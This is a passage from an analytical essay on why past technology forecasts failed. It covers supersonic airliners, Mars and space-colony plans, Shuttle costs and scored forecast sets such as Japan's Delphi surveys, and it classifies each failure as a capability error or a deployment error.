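In the spring of 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. Pan American and TWA had already given up their options on Concorde, so the ban does not explain Concorde's failure, although people often cite it as the cause. It also does not explain why the forecast of 500 failed, because the FAA and Boeing had assumed no supersonic flight over land. Magruder relied on the same assumption when he said that by 1985 traffic on overwater routes would equal all the free world's air traffic in 1970.

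### Too few routes

Concorde could fly about 4,000 miles without refuelling, which was enough to cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific. Its first routes were London to Bahrain and Paris to Rio de Janeiro. It added Washington in May 1976 but could not fly to New York until late 1977 because of local objections to its noise. Malaysia's objections to its sonic boom interrupted a service to Singapore. By the 1990s New York was the only destination with regular year-round flights from both London and Paris.

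With 100 seats each and two crossings a day, the forecast fleet of about 350 Concordes would have offered about 25 million seats a year. In the mid-1970s roughly 12 million passengers a year crossed the North Atlantic by air, and only a small fraction of them flew first class. The forecast could come true only if ordinary travellers flew supersonic too.

### One aircraft, two thresholds

Concorde reached the threshold if the forecast use was carrying passengers at Mach 2, but it never did if the use was carrying them at a fare near the subsonic one, since its first tickets cost about 20% more than first class. The table scores each forecast for both uses. The last forecast is from *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, which still forecast a market for 300 to 500 SSTs even though the American ban would limit them to long routes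 over water.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Threshold: speed | Threshold: speed and fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, 1961: Mach 3 airliner, market for hundreds | 1970 | None flew | Capability | Capability |
| IATA conference, 1967: 1,250 SSTs | 1978 | 9 Concordes sold, and a few Soviet Tu-144s flown | Deployment | Capability |
| BAC, 1967: at least 250 Concordes | 1978 | 9 sold | Deployment | Capability |
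| FAA and Boeing: about 500 American SSTs | 1990 | None built | Capability, condition not met | Capability, condition not met |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1980: 300–500 SSTs | About 2010 | None built | Capability | Capability |

Only the forecasts that Concorde could have fulfilled change class. The American forecasters had stated their threshold explicitly. In August 1963 the FAA asked manufacturers for an aircraft of Mach 2.2 or better with "economic characteristics equal to, or better than" those of the jets then in service. Boeing won the contract by claiming that its aircraft would cost less per seat-mile than its 707. Magruder described a cabin with 90% of its seats in tourist class and said the extra productivity would keep fares stable.

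The British statements of 1968 give no fare, so their fare threshold has to be inferred from the number of aircraft they forecast. Selling hundreds of aircraft would have required economy passengers, which implies a fare near the economy level. By this inference, BAC's forecast was also a capability error.

Concorde's defenders can set a third threshold, a fare that rich travellers and companies would pay, and Concorde met it. British Airways made an operating profit on the aircraft for much of the 1980s and 1990s, after the government had written off the cost of developing and building it. By that standard the forecast was a deployment error, because the aircraft did what its passengers wanted but had too few passengers. But no forecaster who expected hundreds of sales described such a narrow market.

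The small production run only partly explains why Concorde was expensive. A longer run would have lowered its price, but it would not have changed the drag at Mach 2 or the fuel burned per seat. The manufacturers would have needed a different aircraft to get near the subsonic fare.

### What the critics said at the time

Critics forecast Concorde's failure early and mostly for the right reasons. A secret note to the British Prime Minister, Alec Douglas-Home, in June 1964, reproduced in The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister*, said there had always been doubts about the project's cost and usefulness. It put the cost at £275 million or more (the archive's transcript misprints this as billion) and listed operating costs and the "sonic bang" among the unsolved problems. The note predicted that the state airline BOAC, the obvious first customer, would get "yet another unwelcome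 and uneconomic aircraft". BOAC's successor, British Airways, was one of only two airlines that bought Concorde.

The Swedish aviation official Bo Lundberg argued throughout the 1960s that the public would not tolerate the sonic boom and that the aircraft could not be profitable without overland routes. In 1970 American economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed further subsidy. The manufacturers also made a forecast of a kind in 1963 when they refused to put up a quarter of the money, even though they stood to gain if the SST succeeded.

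Opponents also feared that hundreds of SSTs would damage the upper atmosphere. Magruder replied that 400 of them, each making four flights a day, would put no more water into the stratosphere than one severe thunderstorm, but he conceded that scientists were not unanimous and promised research before production. The fear remains untested because only fourteen Concordes entered airline service.

### Supersonic flight in late 2026

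In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA by executive order to repeal the overland ban by 3 December 2025. The FAA missed that date and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal, described in National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), would let operators fly supersonically over land if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 psf. That limit is a tenth of the average in the mildest phase at Oklahoma City. The FAA calls it an interim standard and took comments until 17 August. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that a bill requiring the FAA to allow such flights passed the House in March 2026 and was waiting in the Senate at the end of June.

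Pilots can already meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so at the right height and speed the boom bends back upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with its small test aircraft, XB-1, in February 2025. The method works only up to about Mach 1.3, depending on the weather. At Mach 1.2, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would be a little over an hour shorter.

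NASA's X-59 is meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its long, thin nose spreads out the shock waves so that people below should hear a soft thump of about 75 decibels. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, reached its cruising speed of Mach 1.4 a week later, and had made over 40 flights by late October. The 75 decibels is a design figure, though The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* presents it as something the aircraft has achieved. In September, dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* reported that the booms of the accompanying chase plane had drowned out the X-59's sound on every flight so far. NASA still has to measure the thump and then fly over towns to ask residents about it, as the FAA did in 1964.

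Boom plans a supersonic airliner, Overture, that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over water. It has suggested there is a market for 1,000 supersonic airliners at fares similar to business class. When United Airlines agreed to buy 15 Overtures in 2021, the companies expected the first to leave the factory in 2025 and to carry passengers by 2029. Boom has so far flown only the XB-1, a smaller test aircraft, so the market at those fares is untested. The FAA cannot certify Overture until it sets noise limits for take-off and landing, which it aims to do by the middle of 2027.

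## Settlements in space

Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has walked there since. Two of the Saturn V rockets that NASA, the American space agency, built for Moon missions never flew. This history can make space settlement look at first like another working technology that went unused.

But forecasters of the time expected far more than short visits to the Moon. They gave dates for a Mars landing and for towns in orbit, and they promised a spacecraft that would fly every week for a few million dollars a flight. None of this existed, and some of it needed abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

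### Mars by the 1980s

In early 1969, the Apollo program was about to meet President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. President Nixon asked a Space Task Group under his vice president, Spiro Agnew, what should follow Apollo. According to *Humans to Mars*, a history of Mars plans, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told Agnew that the date for the next great step "could be the early 1980s".

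In the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), the members concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, and recommended a landing before the end of the century. NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year. The date for Mars depended on the budget:

| Programme | Launch to Mars | NASA's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's fastest plan | 1981 | More than the group thought the country would pay |
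| Option I | Mid-1980s | $8–10 billion by 1980 |
| Option II | 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | Decision deferred | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
| Lower bound | None, and no human spaceflight after Apollo's follow-on missions | $2–3 billion |

Nixon rejected the plans "with little hesitation", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In 1980 NASA spent about $5 billion, or a little over $2 billion at 1969 prices. That is the bottom of the range of budgets at which the Task Group had expected human spaceflight to stop altogether.

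The Mars forecast therefore had a funding condition as explicit as the one in the 1976 fusion plan, and the government did not meet it. It is harder to say whether the money would have been enough. The Task Group listed what was still missing, including reliable life support and knowledge of how flights of 500 to 600 days affect the body and mind. At the time, nobody had spent more than 14 days in space. The Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov later spent 437 days aboard the Mir station, which showed that people can survive long flights. Landing may be the harder problem, because the air on Mars is too thin for parachutes to stop a heavy spacecraft. The heaviest vehicle landed there so far weighs about a tonne, and a lander with a crew would weigh tens of tonnes. With Option I's budget, a landing in the 1980s was perhaps possible, but much less likely than the Task Group's wording suggests.

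### O'Neill's colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, began calculating the size of possible space colonies in 1969 as an exercise for his students. O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, proposed pairs of huge cylinders that would spin, so that people living on the inner surface would feel normal weight. Mirrors would let in sunlight, and separate cylinders would hold the farms. The colonies would sit near L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where an object stays in place with little effort. He wrote that colonisation was possible "even with existing technology" and gave the earliest dates he thought achievable:

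| Model | Length | Population | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 10,000 | 1988 |
| 2 | 3.2 km | 100,000–200,000 | 1996 |
| 3 | 10 km | 200,000–2 million | 2002 |
| 4 | 32 km | 200,000–20 million | 2008 |

The upper figures are the most people that each colony's farms could feed.

His plan was cheap because nearly all the material would come from the Moon. Lifting a kilogram to L5 from the Moon takes less than 5% of the energy needed from Earth. An electromagnetic track on the lunar surface would throw a 9-kilogram load into space every second. The first colony would weigh 500,000 tonnes, of which 10,000 would come from Earth. It would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo. Over half of that was for launching people and cargo from Earth. O'Neill assumed a price of $425 a pound for cargo, using rockets built around the engines of the Space Shuttle, which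 NASA was then developing.

In the summer of 1975 a NASA study group estimated the cost of a similar colony, also for 10,000 people. National Space Society's *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter of the group's report, estimates that the colony would take 22 years and cost $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars, nearly five times O'Neill's figure after adjusting for inflation. The group's transport prices were close to his, but it planned to send about 139,000 tonnes from Earth to L5. Much of this was food, water and other supplies for the builders, who would each use 1.7 tonnes a year. The colony also needed 10 million tonnes of lunar material as a shield against cosmic rays, twenty times the mass of O'Neill's whole colony.

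If the United States had begun in 1975 and fully funded the colony, it would have been ready in 1997, nine years after O'Neill's date. The colonists were supposed to repay the cost by building satellites that would beam solar power to Earth. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the summer study put the benefits at 1.02 times the costs, so a 3% cost overrun would have pushed the costs above the benefits.

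### The Shuttle's promised prices

All these plans relied on cheap launches. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT student project of 1976, needed 1,764 Shuttle flights in addition to the 582 that NASA already planned. Early hopes for the Shuttle had been even higher. In 1970 Max Hunter of the aircraft maker Lockheed suggested 95 flights a year at about $350,000 each, according to National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. NASA's official promises two years later were more modest, but it missed them by a wide margin:

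| | Forecast, 1972–75 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | About 50 | 9 in the best year, 4 to 5 on average |
| Flights by the end of 1990 | 581 | 38 |
| Cost of a flight | $7.7 million | Over $140 million by 1985, seven times the forecast after inflation |
| Preparation between flights | 10 working days | 67 days on average by the end of 1985 |
| Orbiters lost | At most 1 in the first 1,000 flights | 2 in 135 |

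GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) put the Shuttle's launch cost at $3,500 per pound. NASA had advertised $160, compared with $900 to $5,600 for existing rockets. NASA's figure left out the cost of developing and buying the Shuttle and assumed a full load on every flight, although the average load in NASA's own plan filled about 12% of the capacity. GAO also doubted that anyone could know how many flights the country would want. A month before GAO reported, NASA had raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779, which made the Shuttle look much more economical.

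The Shuttle forecasts were capability errors, since the vehicle flew but never at the promised price or rate. The work between flights kept the flight rate down. A shortage of customers could have made this a deployment error, but customers were not the limit. At the end of 1985 the Shuttle had a backlog of 44 commercial launch orders, though at a price of $42 million each, less than a third of the real cost. Lack of money is also a weak explanation, because NASA finished developing the Shuttle for only 15% more than it had projected.

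The gap is even wider for lifetime costs. GAO's numbers, which include development, come to about $28 million a flight in 1971 dollars. In 2011 SpaceNews put the whole programme at $209 billion in 2010 dollars, or nearly $1.6 billion a flight, more than ten times GAO's figure after inflation. The difference is larger still per passenger. The NASA group of 1975 expected each Shuttle to carry 30 people at $440,000 a head. Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) cites the policy researcher Roger Pielke's estimate that the actual cost was $200 to $250 million per person launched. That is over a hundred times the forecast after inflation, partly because a Shuttle never carried more than eight people.

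The summer study's budget included $114.3 billion for transport. If all of it had cost seven times the estimate, as the Shuttle's flights did by 1985, transport alone would have cost about $800 billion, four times the budget for the whole colony.

### Living away from Earth

Rockets worked, and people could live in orbit for several months at a time. The International Space Station has been occupied continuously since November 2000. But no more than 19 people have been in orbit at once, a number reached in September 2024, and no one lives off Earth permanently. The NASA group had named two "critical gaps in present knowledge": how ordinary people's bodies would cope, and how closed ecological systems behave. It set aside $1.5 billion for research on them, less than 1% of the total.

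The largest test of a closed ecological system was Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse covering 1.3 hectares in Arizona. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew about four-fifths of their food and lost about a sixth of their body weight on average. In the first sixteen months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14%, roughly equivalent to the air at 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming oxygen faster than the plants released it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, which plants could have turned back into oxygen, but much of it reacted with the building's concrete. Of the 25 species of vertebrates, 19 died out, and so did all the insects that pollinated the plants. A second crew in 1994 grew nearly all its food but left after six months, during a dispute between the project's owner and managers.

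The Biosphere 2 experiment began three years after O'Neill's first colony was due to open. Its crew lived in normal gravity, had plentiful electricity from outside and could leave. Lunar Palace 1, a smaller Chinese facility, later did better. From 2017 to 2018, groups of four volunteers took turns living inside it for a total of 370 days, recycling their air and water and growing most of their food. Small closed systems may therefore be achievable, though nobody has run one in space. The International Space Station recycles most of its water, but all its regular food comes from Earth.

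Protecting settlers from radiation takes a large mass of shielding. Instruments on the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and about 0.65 on the surface. A year of travel and 500 days on the ground would therefore expose an astronaut to roughly 970 millisieverts, while NASA's career limit is 600. A few metres of soil would protect a settlement on Mars or the Moon. Settlers in open space would have to bring the soil with them, and all the lunar material that spacecraft have brought back to Earth weighs less than 400 kilograms.

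O'Neill's colonies would spin to imitate gravity, but it is unclear whether people could live with the rotation, which in his first model would be almost three turns a minute. Settlers on the Moon would have a sixth of their normal weight, and on Mars three-eighths. The longest anyone has lived under either is three days, on the last Apollo mission. A permanent population needs children, and nobody knows whether they would develop normally in low gravity. No mammal has conceived and given birth in space. In 1979 a Soviet satellite carried male and female rats that could mate, but none of the females gave birth. Japanese researchers have grown mouse embryos aboard the space station, but only for four days of a pregnancy that lasts about three weeks.

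### Money and political will

Many people in the space field think that governments simply stopped paying, and the budget figures support this view. NASA received 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, at the height of Apollo's construction. Its share fell to 2.3% in 1969, the year of the first landing, and to about 1% in 1975, and it is below 0.5% today. From the mid-1960s to 1973, the number of contractor employees working for NASA fell from 377,000 to 100,000, according to *After Skylab, 1973-1991*. The decline began well before Nixon took office. Spaceflight History's *MSSR as MEM (1967-1968)* notes that neither President Johnson's administration nor Congress had supported a lunar base or a Mars mission.

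Lack of money also shaped the Shuttle. NASA wanted a fully reusable vehicle, but in 1971 the White House budget office limited development spending to $5 billion over five years. NASA gave up full reuse and chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate. With a larger budget, it might have built a vehicle that cost less to fly. This is plausible but unproven, since full reuse would have been even harder to engineer.

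The argument works less well for colonies than for Mars. O'Neill's first colony was supposed to cost $30.7 billion, or at most about $160 billion in 2010 dollars. The United States spent more than that on the Shuttle alone, so Congress was evidently willing to spend that much, though over a longer period. But that sum would not have built the colony he described.

The argument is stronger when applied to the research that would have resolved the unknowns. This research was cheap by comparison, but governments did little of it. In 2005, for example, NASA cancelled a space station centrifuge that would have kept small animals at Martian gravity. Some questions about settlement remain open because nobody paid to answer them. The necessary abilities still did not exist by the forecast dates.

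The parts of the space forecasts therefore failed for different reasons. The Mars landing forecast failed because the funding it assumed never came. The large orbital colony was a capability error. The launch price, lunar mines and closed farms it depended on did not exist, and even with full funding, the 1975 schedule would not have delivered it by 1988. Permanent settlement was also a capability error, and nobody has had the chance to find out how many people would move. Antarctica is a discouraging comparison, because it has air, water and supply ships, and scientists have staffed year-round stations there since the 1950s, but it has no permanent population.

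The Moon is a case of a working technology left unused. In July 1969 NASA proposed a lunar base by 1976, according to its account of the Task Group. It had a rocket and a lander that could reach the site, and a small outpost with visiting crews would not have needed people to have children there or grow food in a closed system, but the government stopped buying the rockets.

### Launch prices and current schedules

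Launches have become much cheaper since SpaceX began to land and reuse the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket. A Falcon 9 flight costs a customer about $70 million and can put about 17 tonnes into low orbit, which is roughly $4,000 a kilogram. The NASA group of 1975 assumed $200 a kilogram for its heavy cargo rocket, or roughly $1,000 in today's money, so the price is still about four times what the colony needed. Starship, a fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, would reach $1,000 a kilogram if it carried 100 tonnes for $100 million. Its eleven test flights up to October 2025 carried only dummy satellites.

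The American government has again set target dates for landing astronauts on the Moon. In 2019 it aimed to do so by 2024. An executive order of December 2025 set targets of 2028 for the landing and 2030 for the first parts of a permanent outpost. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on the Artemis II mission. Under the plan that NASA revised in February 2026, the next flight will test landing craft in Earth orbit in 2027, and the one after that will attempt the landing. China intends to land its own astronauts by 2030. Both countries plan bases for temporary crews rather than settlers.

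NASA's most exact target for sending people to Mars has been the 2030s. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2017 that he aimed to send the first people there in 2024. In February 2026 he said that the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, because that could perhaps be done in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty.

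## How often each kind of error occurs in large sets of forecasts

Famous forecasts, such as those of thinking machines, fusion power, nuclear ships, supersonic airliners and space colonies, are a poor sample of all forecasts. People remember a forecast if it was bold, if a government spent heavily on the technology, or if it left something to look at. Visitors can still walk through a Concorde, for example, but only documents remain of machines that nobody managed to build.

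Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, of which 70 come true, 20 are capability errors and 10 are deployment errors. If half of the machines that worked but went unused become well known, and only a tenth of the machines that never worked do, the public will remember five deployment errors and two capability errors. Deployment errors would then make up 71% of the remembered failures but only a third of all failures. The bias could also run the other way, since a prediction of towns in orbit is memorable even if nobody builds one. Researchers can avoid both biases by scoring every prediction on a list written in advance.

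### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of eight people rate how each forecast had turned out, and they judged about 45% accurate. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. If a fifth of the forecasts concerned computing and communications, about 36% of the rest must have been judged accurate.

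Albright attributed the difference to steady improvement in the components of computers and communication networks. Component prices had been falling for years, so a forecaster could extrapolate the trend and ask what people would do with cheaper machines. Other fields had fewer such trends.

Human hibernation was among the worst-rated items and is clearly a capability error. Kahn and Wiener expected people to be put into hibernation for months. Nobody has done this, although doctors can cool a patient to protect the brain during an operation or after a cardiac arrest.

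The panel also gave a low rating to the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, which is harder to classify. In July 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert and dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep in a few seconds. The explosion also spread fallout over several states. In 1970 a government commission on a new canal through Central America advised against counting on nuclear excavation, and the American programme ended in 1977 without any commercial projects. Nuclear excavation is a deployment error if the threshold is only moving earth cheaply. But it seems fairer to require that the site and its neighbours also be left safe, since ships have to be able to use a canal, and by that threshold it is a capability error.

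In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review of attempts to score long-range forecasts, Muehlhauser wrote that such forecasts are often too vague to judge, rarely come with probabilities and usually have no simple baseline to compare them with. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 "very likely" innovations has all these faults. One item covers lasers for measuring, cutting, communication, weapons and several other purposes, so a judge has to decide how many of these uses are enough to count the forecast as correct. If "very likely" means a chance of 85%, about 85 of the 100 innovations should have arrived, and a score of 45 shows great overconfidence. If it means only "more likely than not", the score is only a little low.

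### Japan's surveys of experts

The largest scored set of forecasts comes from Japan, whose government has used Delphi surveys roughly every five years since 1971 to ask experts about the next thirty years of science and technology. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, put the average number of participants in large science and technology Delphi surveys at about 2,000. Japan's surveys are unusual in having continued without a break, which lets later experts check earlier forecasts.

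For each survey, panels of specialists write several hundred topics. A topic is one sentence describing a future event, and its wording places the event at one of four stages: explaining a phenomenon, developing a technology, bringing it into practical use, or its widespread use. Thousands of experts then say, over two rounds of questions, when they expect each event. The organisers take the median answer as the forecast date, so half of the respondents expect the event sooner and half later or not at all.

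In 2009 and 2010, twelve panels working on the ninth survey also judged the topics of the first five. NISTEP's *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査* (2010), the report on the ninth survey, gives the counts behind these percentages:

| Survey | Topics judged | Wholly true | Partly true | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 615 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| 1977 | 645 | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| 1982 | 779 | 25% | 49% | 26% |
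| 1987 | 1,018 | 17% | 52% | 31% |
| 1992 | 995 | 10% | 60% | 31% |
| All five | 4,052 | 21% | 49% | 30% |

NISTEP usually says that about 70% of the topics came true, but most of these came true only in part. A panel could mark a topic "partly true" if one of several events in it had happened, if some of what it required existed, or if its wording was loose enough to allow either answer. Panels applied these criteria generously. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that the 2009 panels gave partial credit to "artificial intelligence technology that mimicks the thought process in the brain", which the 1992 survey had forecast for 2017.

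The panels also ignored lateness, because many events are hard to date. They asked only whether an event had happened by the end of 2009. If a technology was forecast for 1985 and arrived in 2008, the forecast therefore counts as a success, although it would be a 23-year error by the definitions used for the famous cases.

The choice of topics raised the score a little more. NISTEP left out topics with dates after 2009 unless they had already come true. Of the 922 topics in the 1992 survey with dates up to 2009, 618 (67%) had come true at least in part. NISTEP then added 73 topics that had arrived early, which brought the rate to 69%. Those 73 show that experts can be too pessimistic. Of the 46 life science topics with dates from 2010 onwards, 29 had come true wholly or partly by 2009, compared with 2 of 20 in energy and 1 of 19 in space.

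The share of topics that came true in full fell from 35% for the 1971 survey to 10% for the 1992 survey, partly because the older topics had more time. But *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, compared the surveys twenty years after each was done and still found a decline, from 28% to 10%. The mix of topics also changed. Topics about widespread use rose from 19% of the 1971 survey to between 25% and 31% of the later ones, and the institute notes that panels often marked these partly true because it is hard to say when a technology has spread widely enough.

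Near-term forecasts came true much more often than distant ones. In the surveys of 1971, 1977 and 1982, more than 80% of the topics that experts expected within 15 years had come true wholly or partly by 2009. The rate was about 70% for topics expected in 16 to 20 years, about 50% for 21 to 25 years, and a little over 30% for the most distant ones.

A later assessment gave nearly the same overall result. About 70% of its 1,596 topics had come true wholly or partly, according to 未来工学研究所's summary, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023). The sample included 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 found only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked as not true. Staff first searched press releases and news reports for evidence, then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts, and specialists made the final judgement. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone was probably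 somewhat higher, since the 147 older topics were included because they had already failed once.

### The reasons the panels gave

When a topic had not come true by its date, the panels of 2009 gave one or more of five reasons. Yokoo lists examples of each. The last column of this table applies the distinction between capability errors and deployment errors to them:

| Reason | Example | Forecast for | Kind of error |
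|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | An HIV vaccine | 2003 | Capability |
| Social problems | Organ transplants nearly as common in Japan as in Europe and the United States | 2001 | Deployment |
| Cost | Power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it | 2005 | Depends on the threshold |
| Another technology took over | Car navigation by fibre-optic gyroscope | 2004 | Usually deployment |
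| Little need | Electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signal | 2001 | Deployment, if anyone had built it |

Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health care, they accounted for more than 75% of the failures in all five surveys. Cost mattered most in energy and natural resources, transport and construction, and space and marine technology, and in some of these fields it was the most common reason. In the 1987 survey, cost and technical problems were about equally common reasons for failures in energy.

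In the 1977 survey, forecasts about forestry and leisure failed overwhelmingly because there was little need for the technology. In communications, another technology often met the need first. For example, experts in 1992 expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines called ISDN by 2004, but the Internet made it unnecessary. Yokoo's English article seems to attribute about 30% of all failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to this cause, but the Japanese original, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), gives that figure for communications alone.

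Social problems and lack of need accounted for a larger share of the failures in the 1971 and 1977 surveys than in later ones. Yokoo attributes this to the early surveys having more topics with a social side, such as city planning. Time may also have contributed, because by 2009 engineers had worked for 38 years on the 1971 topics but for only 17 on the 1992 topics. Each technical problem they solved removed a topic from the list of failures, while topics that nobody wanted stayed on it. The extra time can explain only part of the change, because the total share of failures was almost the same for old and new surveys.

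The Japanese record therefore supports the view that most failed technology forecasts contain capability errors. But NISTEP charted the reasons for failure by field and gave no total, so the record does not give an overall ratio of capability errors to deployment errors. The reasons are also less clear than they look.

One problem is that "little need" can explain why nobody developed a technology. In 1977, experts expected people to program computers by voice by 1996. The 2009 panels attributed the failure to little need. But speech recognition in 1996 was slow and made many mistakes, so programmers never got to accept or reject a version that worked well. Under the rule that the earliest failure decides the class, this is a capability error, even though weak demand may have been why so few companies worked on it.

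Disposal of high-level nuclear waste shows the same difficulty with "social problems". The 1992 survey forecast practical disposal by 2009, and the panels blamed society for the delay, understandably, since few towns want a repository. But in the year the panels gave their reasons, experts answering the ninth survey expected engineers to demonstrate disposal that would last thousands of years only in 2025, and expected its use in Japan only in 2034. Their topic was stricter than the 1992 one, because it required disposal at any depth underground. Still, if the method was unproven, public opposition was at most a secondary obstacle.

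A failed forecast can still be partly right. Experts surveyed in 1987 and 1992 forecast large solar cells made of amorphous silicon that would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The expert panels attributed the failure to technical difficulty, and cells of that material are still far less efficient. But ordinary solar panels made of crystalline silicon now exceed 20%, so the experts were right about what people would want from a solar panel, though wrong about the material.

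### Schnaars and the market

Steven Schnaars, an American marketing professor, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Megamistakes* (1989). He reviewed forecasts of new products and growth markets from business magazines and other publications over the previous few decades, and found that most had failed. In his view, forecasters had been captivated by the technology and had not asked who would buy it. Many of the products worked but offered customers too little benefit for the price.

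AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera, is a typical case. The company began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The equipment worked, but a subscription cost $160 a month, and a set was useless unless the other person had one too. The service never had more than about 500 subscribers.

The two records disagree mainly because they sampled different things. Schnaars looked at products that somebody expected to sell soon. In most cases a company had already built a prototype and was preparing to launch the product, so the technical problems were largely solved. The Japanese panels mostly listed research goals. In each survey, 69% to 81% of the topics were about explaining, developing or first using something, and such topics can rarely fail for lack of public demand.

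Which kind of error is more common can depend entirely on the technologies sampled. Suppose that people use 60% of the technologies that reach their threshold, both in a sample of research goals and in a sample of products. Of 100 research goals with a 60% chance of reaching the threshold, 40 would be capability errors and 24 would be deployment errors. Of 100 products with a 95% chance, 5 would be capability errors and 38 would be deployment errors. Schnaars and the Japanese panels could therefore both be right about their own samples, and a reader who wants to apply either result to a new forecast should first ask how close the technology is to working.

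Stage of development does not explain everything. Schnaars studied marketing, and the members of the Japanese panels were mostly scientists and engineers, so each may have found the causes they knew best. His list of products also leaned towards consumer goods, which buyers can refuse one at a time. A hospital waiting for a drug against the spread of cancer has no such choice. Patients' demand for such a drug has not been in question, but its forecast date has repeatedly moved back. In 1977, Japanese experts forecast methods to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to 1999 or 2003, then 2002 or 2005, then 2007 or 2011. The ninth survey forecast a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032.

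### Accuracy by field and time span

Other scored sets do not record why forecasts failed, but they show which kinds of forecast are more accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, a balance the famous cases do not show.

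Carie Mullins, a member of the team, extended the work to forecasts with longer time spans in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). These forecasts matter here because most of the famous failures had deadlines ten to thirty years away, the range in which the Japanese surveys also did worst.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data. Kott and Perconti similarly found that military forecasts about acquiring and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as the power of weapons. In the Japanese surveys, 49% of the communications topics of 1987 had fully come true by 2009, compared with 17% of all topics. Transport and energy scored low in all five surveys. Fusion power, nuclear vehicles and supersonic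 airliners belong to those two fields, so an account based on famous cases draws heavily on the fields where forecasters have done worst.

Simon's forecasts of machine intelligence are an exception, because they were about computers but failed badly. This is probably because the successful forecasts were about faster, cheaper and better-connected machines, where forecasters had a trend to follow. Simon and Minsky were forecasting what programs would be able to do, and no one in the 1960s had a measured trend for that.

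### Where cost belongs

Expert judgement cannot settle whether the failures that panels blamed on cost were capability errors or deployment errors. In a field where technical problems and cost each caused 40% of the failures, capability errors make up 40% of them if high cost counts as a lack of demand, and 80% if it counts as a failure to reach the threshold. The figures for energy in the 1987 survey were close to these, so which error was more common there depends almost entirely on how one classes cost.

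The wording of a forecast can sometimes settle which kind of error it contains. In 1992 experts expected deep-sea metal mining to be economic by 2006. Mining never became cheap enough, and because the forecast specified that it would be economic, the failure is a capability error. A 1977 forecast was even more exact. Experts expected that by 1995 there would be solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20% and a price no more than a thousandth of the current one. Solar cells cost roughly $77 a watt in 1977, and by 2024 Chinese factories were selling cells that met the efficiency target for about 4 cents a watt. If the forecast referred to the price of a finished cell, it came true almost thirty years late, and the delay was a capability error.

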